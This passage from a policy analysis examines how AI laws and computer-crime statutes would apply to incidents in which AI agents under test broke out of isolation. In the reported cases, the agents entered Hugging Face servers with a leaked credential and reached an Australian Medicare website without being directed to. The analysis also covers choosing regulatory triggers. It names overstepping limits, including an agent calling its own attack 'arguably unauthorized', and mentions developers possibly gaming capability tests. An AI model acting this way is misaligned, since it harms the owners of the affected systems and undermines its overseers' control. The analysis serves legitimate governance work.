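OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by August 12. If it learned of the intrusion that day and South Korea's draft notice had applied, it would have had to send the science ministry a first report by August 13. Vietnam's deadline would have been August 15 for an emergency or loss of control, or August 19 for another serious incident. OpenAI's email arrived on September 10.

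In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met Vietnam's deadline and perhaps South Korea's, because it announced its role the day after discovering it. By then the intrusion had been public for five days, so the company had little to gain from staying silent. A reporting duty matters more when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion.

General cybersecurity laws usually require the victim of an intrusion to report it, which doesn't solve this problem. Services Australia could not have reported an intrusion it didn't know about. In South Korea and Vietnam, an AI developer would report to the science ministry, so the ministry would still have to warn the victim.

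No deadline would have helped between June 18 and August, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the intrusion. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing. South Korea's Article 32 requires monitoring, but only for the systems it covers. A duty that begins when a company learns of an incident can give the company a reason not to look hard for incidents. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny, so a smaller lab might be tempted to skip such a review.

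The law in California, OpenAI's home state, might not have led to a report either, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

### A lab's test, a customer's agent and a human attacker

The laws can give a different result when a customer is using the agent. Suppose a retailer in Seoul pays for an agent built on a frontier model and asks it to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier keeps its price list behind a password. The agent breaks in and copies the list, although the retailer only wanted published prices.

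The event is technically much like the Medicare intrusion, but here the lab has provided the model to a customer. If the model met South Korea's three conditions, Article 32 would require the lab to assess and reduce this risk. The retailer would probably be a "user" without duties under the Act, since it uses the agent only to do its own shopping.

In Vietnam, the retailer would be a deployer and would have to notify the authorities if the incident was serious, and the agent's provider would have to help deal with it. In China, an agent offered to the public would need to be filed or registered, but the required tests don't cover whether an agent stays within its instructions. Japan's current law would again require only cooperation. Under Australia's plan, the frontier lab would have to manage serious risks from its model, but the government has announced no duty for the retailer.

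It is also harder to say who was at fault when a customer is involved. The lab trained the model, a software company may have built the agent, and the retailer decided what the agent could access. The retailer would deserve more of the blame if it had told the agent to get the prices "whatever it takes" than if it had asked only for published prices. Investigators would need a record of the instructions and the agent's actions. OpenAI could reconstruct what happened at Hugging Face in detail because it had kept its agents' written reasoning and messages, but a small retailer may have no such record.

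Now suppose a criminal tells the same agent to break into the supplier's website. The criminal clearly chose the target, and ordinary criminal law covers that person whether the tool is an AI agent or a stolen password. AI laws matter here mainly because they require safeguards from the developer.

These laws also fit deliberate misuse better than an intrusion nobody requested. Japan's Article 16 expressly covers the use of AI for a wrongful purpose. If South Korea's law covered the model, the risk assessment would have to consider misuse. A Chinese evaluator can test whether a service refuses illegal requests. Such a test is useful against a criminal who asks for help with an attack, but it would not have caught the Medicare agent, which had received a harmless request about medical spending.

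This difference can mislead a company that has focused mostly on preventing misuse. Before releasing a model, a developer can add filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI left some of these filters off in its tests to measure the models' full hacking ability. During such a test, the lab has to rely more on isolation and monitoring. Most AI laws in force either don't mention these measures or don't apply them to unreleased models.

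### Computer-crime law and the problem of intent

Laws against hacking apply regardless of a model's size, release or risk tier, so they can cover an intrusion that an AI law doesn't. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

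Australia's basic hacking offense is in section 478.1 of its Criminal Code. It has three main elements:

- the person "causes any unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data";
- the person "intends to cause the access or modification";
- the person "knows that the access or modification is unauthorised".

Prosecutors might be able to prove the first element against OpenAI. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it", and OpenAI trained the agent, gave it a task and ran it. Prosecutors would also have to show that the data was "restricted", meaning that an access control system protected it. This could be difficult for a public website that the agent entered without an account or password, even though some of the files were not meant for the public.

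The other two elements are much harder to prove. OpenAI's staff wanted research on medical spending, and there is no sign that anyone there chose the Medicare website as a target or knew about the intrusion while it was happening. Bot Mutiny reports that Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". He said this as part of an apology, but a defense lawyer would make the same argument.

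In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff intended the agents to exploit weaknesses in software that OpenAI had set up for the test. Intending that does not amount to intending an attack on another company's servers.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't prove what any person at OpenAI knew. In the reasoning OpenAI published, one agent noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of knowledge. But an agent isn't a person in law, and staff might not have read its reasoning until weeks later.

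To prove what a company intended or knew under Australia's Code, prosecutors can rely on the acts of its directors or senior managers, or on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offense. They could point to the late-May warning and the tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI would reply that it had isolated the tests to stop the agents from attacking anyone. Careless isolation might be negligent, but section 478.1 requires more than negligence.

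A future case could be easier to prosecute. The Code's definition of intention includes being aware that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If a lab's agents had broken out every time it ran a test, and it repeated the test without new barriers, prosecutors could argue that it knew they would break out again. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, so labs will find it harder to say that such behavior surprised them. Still, a lab could know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one will break into a particular computer.

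Japan reaches a similar result with two statutes. Article 3 of its Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access bans unauthorized access without mentioning intent, but Article 38 of the Penal Code provides that "An act performed without the intent to commit a crime is not punishable", unless another law makes an exception. Prosecutors would therefore have to find a person who intended the access.

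Requiring intent makes sense, because without it a programmer whose faulty backup tool connected to the wrong server could be guilty of hacking. The requirement causes few problems with ordinary software, because a program that breaks into a computer usually does so on someone's instructions. But a company can benefit from an agent that chooses its own methods while nobody intends the crimes it commits along the way. The more an agent decides for itself, the weaker the evidence against any person is likely to be.

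The Australian intrusion has not led to a prosecution. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over it. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, a view that would make a conviction even less likely.

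A victim could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The victim would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused a loss that the law compensates. Hugging Face could at least point to the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing dozens of servers. Services Australia would have a weaker claim because the agent took no personal data and left no lasting damage. The government did, however, have to set up a task force, check its systems and carry out a rapid review.

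## Choosing a trigger when drafting a law

A law to prevent intrusions like OpenAI's has to cover unreleased models, while one to protect job applicants has to cover even tiny programs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group, suggests matching the trigger to the law's aim. For example, a law against the misuse of hacking abilities could use test results as its trigger, and a law about society's dependence on AI could use the number of commercial users a model has.

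| Trigger | What to measure | Who has the information | Earliest use | How to avoid it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used | Developer, partly its cloud provider | Before training | Distill a larger model, or use more computing per answer | Fast |
| Tested capability | Results on set tasks | Developer or outside testers | Once there is a model to test | Don't test, or lower the score | Depends on the test |
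| Company's size or spending | Revenue or research budget | The company | Before training | Split the company | Slowly |
| Official designation | Criteria in the law | Developer, until officials ask | When officials learn of the model | Secrecy, or a court challenge | Fast, unless officials update the list |
| Autonomy and tools | Permissions and unapproved actions | Whoever sets up the agent | When the agent gets its tools | Add token human approval | Slowly |
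| Incidents | Harm or a near miss | Developer or victim | After the event | Don't look for incidents | Hardly at all |

### Training compute as a first filter

The main arguments about compute date from 2024, soon after the EU and the United States adopted their thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that more training compute tends to make a model better at prediction, that better prediction tends to bring greater abilities, and that greater abilities tend to bring more risk. They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these links is exact. They still preferred it to other measures because a developer can estimate it before training and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold leaves out small companies. They estimated that the compute for a training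 run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million.

One proposal is to use compute only as a first filter. Developers would have to report and test any model above a compute threshold, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as separate tools that can't replace each other. The EU partly follows this approach, since a developer above its threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

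Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed threshold. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Better data and training methods also let small models beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures.

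Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of a threshold, which is a first filter that only has to find the models that deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is a good defense of using compute to find the most advanced models, but a dangerous small model would fall below the threshold and never reach the testing stage.

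At least one model in use now exceeds 10^26 training operations, so Hooker's complaint that none did is out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run so far, about 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year.

A threshold that rises as the largest models grow would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a developer couldn't be sure before training where the threshold would be, because a rival might be training a larger model in secret. A model could also fall below the threshold when someone trains a bigger one, even though it is no safer than before.

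If officials adjust the compute threshold instead, the law should state which of two trends matters more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But falling hardware prices also bring more small companies above it, so officials have a reason to raise it.

Drafters can also set a lower threshold for one field. The revoked American order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this because the link between compute and ability is less well established in biology. Specialized biology tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful could cover many developers.

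### Reasoning models, distillation and running costs

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Such models can improve their answers with extra computing that doesn't count as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

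*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that using 10 times as much computing on a task helps about as much as training the model with 5 times as much. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 10,000 times the normal computing on a task could therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. Many methods stop helping well before that point. The gains are largest where the model can check its answer, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is probably similar, because an agent can usually tell whether it has broken in.

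A law could count the compute used to run a model as well as to train it, but the same model would then be above the threshold for a customer who pays for long answers and below it for one who doesn't. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Since the leading developers now train their models this way, this second threshold would work much like a general threshold of 10^24. It would cover Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, which South Korea's compute test leaves out.

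Ord and Caputo (2025) wrote when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. Frontier training compute has kept growing since, so a high compute threshold still covers many of the most capable models. But it misses more of the small ones, partly because of distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that distilled models can keep much of a larger model's performance and run on private hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

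*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends that regulators assume distillation has reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 10. For the distilled student model in the earlier example, this would raise the total from 1.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are still a useful first check but need to be paired with rules on how models are run. He reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and they are much less effective when people run models on their own computers.

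### Objections to South Korea's threshold

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a 2025 paper from an American technology think tank, objects that compute measures a developer's inputs rather than what its product does. A threshold that suits language models might miss powerful image-recognition models, and a little fine-tuning can greatly change a model's effects. ITIF would drop the threshold and have South Korea's AI safety institute test products after release.

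ITIF is right that compute alone is a poor measure of risk, but Article 32 of South Korea's Act has two further conditions. The institute would also need to decide which of the many products on sale to test first, and compute could help with that. Tests after release would come too late if a model caused harm while still in the lab.

BSA, the software trade group, objects more to who bears the duties. It wants a fine-tuner's duties limited to the fine-tuner's own changes, and it doesn't want the original developer to be automatically responsible for what others do later. Under those rules, nobody could be responsible for a danger that arises only from combining the two companies' work.

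BSA also complains that companies can't tell which modifications count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests a clear rule, originally for the American order, that counts fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Under that rule, the software company in the earlier South Korean example would have no duties, because it added only about 6%. The rule's weakness is that a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

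The opposite criticism, made in an opinion piece published by IAPP, is that a threshold ten times the EU's will cover very few models. Both criticisms can be right, because the same threshold can cover a large model that is harmless and miss a small one that is dangerous.

### Tested capability

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A law with this definition would cover a strong open-weight model however much compute was used to train it. It could miss a specialized model that scores poorly overall but is dangerous in one field, so the law would also need tests for specific dangers, such as hacking.

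Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that those abilities are hardest to judge during training. They also warn that a lab would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. Heim and Koessler add that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

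The law can reduce both problems by deciding who must test based on something easier to measure, such as compute or spending, and by having outsiders run some of the tests.

### The company's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Such a law could apply before a training run begins. It could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as a stolen training method, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or dozens of small models working together.

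A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and a split would be easy to notice among so few large labs. The sample text requires a company to decide which of its research counts as advanced AI, so applying the trigger takes slightly more than reading a total from the accounts.

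The two authors admit that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Some Chinese developers of open-weight models, for example, might spend less than $1 billion. A government would also struggle to check the accounts of a foreign company with no local office.

The revenue and user tests in South Korea's Act only determine which foreign companies need a local representative. ITIF opposes these tests and argues that risk, not a company's size or location, should trigger oversight. But a size test is reasonable for this purpose because a representative costs money and a tiny company may have few local users.

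### Official designation

Designation lets officials cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous. The European Commission can consider factors such as a model's parameters, training data and number of users. A drafter who copies this power should also give officials the right to demand test results, because otherwise they can designate only the models they happen to hear about.

The power works best as a backup, because it can't cover a new model until officials have studied it. A developer should be able to challenge the decision, but the law could require basic precautions in the meantime.

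### An agent's autonomy and tools

A drafter could cover any AI system that can run commands or use a network without a person approving each action. Ansari argues that an agent's abilities depend as much on the software and tools around the model as on the model. This trigger would cover agents built on small models, which a compute threshold would miss.

The company that sets up an agent knows which tools the agent has, but may not know what the agent can do with them. Agents can get around their controls, as they did in the Hugging Face case, so the definition should cover any agent that could reach a network if its controls failed, not only agents with permission to use one.

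To stop companies from relying on token approval, the law could require the reviewer to have enough time and information to refuse. A wider definition will cover more ordinary office software as agents spread, so the duties should start small. Limited permissions and a log of the agent's commands would be enough for most products.

### Incidents

An incident is the most direct evidence of danger, and a trigger based on incidents is slow to become outdated because it depends more on the harm than on the technology. But it takes effect later than any other trigger, so it can't replace duties to prevent harm.

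BSA points out that a developer may not hear about an incident at a customer's site unless the customer reports it. A law could solve this by requiring whoever runs the agent to tell the developer. BSA also wants companies to be able to use their existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents, which would avoid duplicate paperwork without weakening the duty.

### Requiring all conditions or any one

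Suppose a country has eight AI models. A large lab made the first five, and three small companies made the others. A model passes the hacking test if it can break into a test network unaided.

| Model | At least 10^26 operations? | Passes the hacking test? | Developer spends over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab's unreleased research model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
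| Lab's old flagship | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lab's small distilled model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lab's spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight coding model | No | Yes | No |
| Large video model | Yes | No | No |
| Gardening chatbot | No | No | No |

Four of the eight models can hack. The number that a law covers depends on how it combines the conditions.

| Rule | Models covered | Hacking-capable models covered |
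|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Hacking test only | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Spending only | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| All three conditions | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| At least two conditions | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Any one condition | 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Hacking test, or both compute and spending | 5 | 4 of 4 |

A law that applies only to models meeting all three conditions covers no harmless model, but it misses the distilled model and the open-weight one. If meeting any one condition is enough, the law covers every model that can hack, but also the spam filter, the video model and the old flagship.

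The hacking test looks perfect here only because the table assumes that someone has tested all eight models. Under Heim and Koessler's approach, the developers of the four models above the compute threshold would have to test them. Two would pass, so the heavier duties would apply to the same two models as under the "all three" rule, but the regulator would also have learned about the other two.

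The choice also affects how easily a developer can avoid the duties. Under an "all" rule, a model is exempt if it fails just one condition, such as South Korea's requirement of "broad" effects, whereas under an "any" rule it must fail every condition.

A law can use both rules for different duties. It could require a company to notify the regulator if any one condition is met, since this takes little work even for the maker of a spam filter. An expensive outside evaluation could be required only if the model meets the hacking test, or if the compute and spending conditions are both met.

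### Training, internal use or release

If duties begin only at release, no rule in the table covers the lab's research model. The "all three" rule then covers one model and the "any one" rule covers six. For agents, when duties begin can matter more than the threshold, since the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Duties that begin with training need a trigger the developer already knows, such as planned compute or the company's spending. At that stage a lab can reasonably be expected to protect the model from theft, isolate its agents and monitor what they do, but it can't yet publish a full account of the model's abilities.

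A law that uses "internal use" as a middle stage needs to define the term carefully. OpenAI's Australian intrusions happened during training and evaluation, so a rule that began when employees started using a finished model for their work might have been too late. A better starting point would be the first time the model can run commands or reach other computers, even in a test.

Release is the easiest stage for officials to observe, and it suits duties toward customers, such as publishing test results. The main objection to duties that apply before release is that they could slow research and expose trade secrets. The law could limit these problems by requiring a lab to take precautions and notify the regulator, without making it wait for permission.

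Regulating the company avoids the need for some of these definitions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by Ball, argues that regulating the company can cover all its models, whether for internal or public use. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running. Nobody would then have to decide whether an update had created a "new" model.

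### Reporting incidents below the threshold

Suppose someone builds an agent on the open-weight coding model from the table, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to. If the law requires a model to meet all three conditions even for incident reports, nobody has to report the break-in, although the model's small size does not reduce the harm to the hospital.

A drafter can apply costly testing duties to a few developers and a reporting duty to all developers. Vietnam's duty to report serious incidents already covers all risk tiers. Such a duty would cover all eight models in the table, but the gardening chatbot's developer would have nothing to report unless a serious incident occurred.

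The definition of an incident would have to exclude ordinary wrong answers. For small companies, it could cover deaths, serious injuries, major damage and any case in which an AI system enters someone else's computer without permission. Unauthorized entry should count even if the system takes nothing, because the Medicare intrusion did little harm but revealed a serious weakness in OpenAI's controls.

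A duty to report incidents is also different from a duty to search for them, and no startup could afford a search like OpenAI's. The law could require large labs to search, and smaller companies to keep basic logs and report what they learn. Companies of both kinds should tell the victim as well as the government, since the victim has to repair the system.
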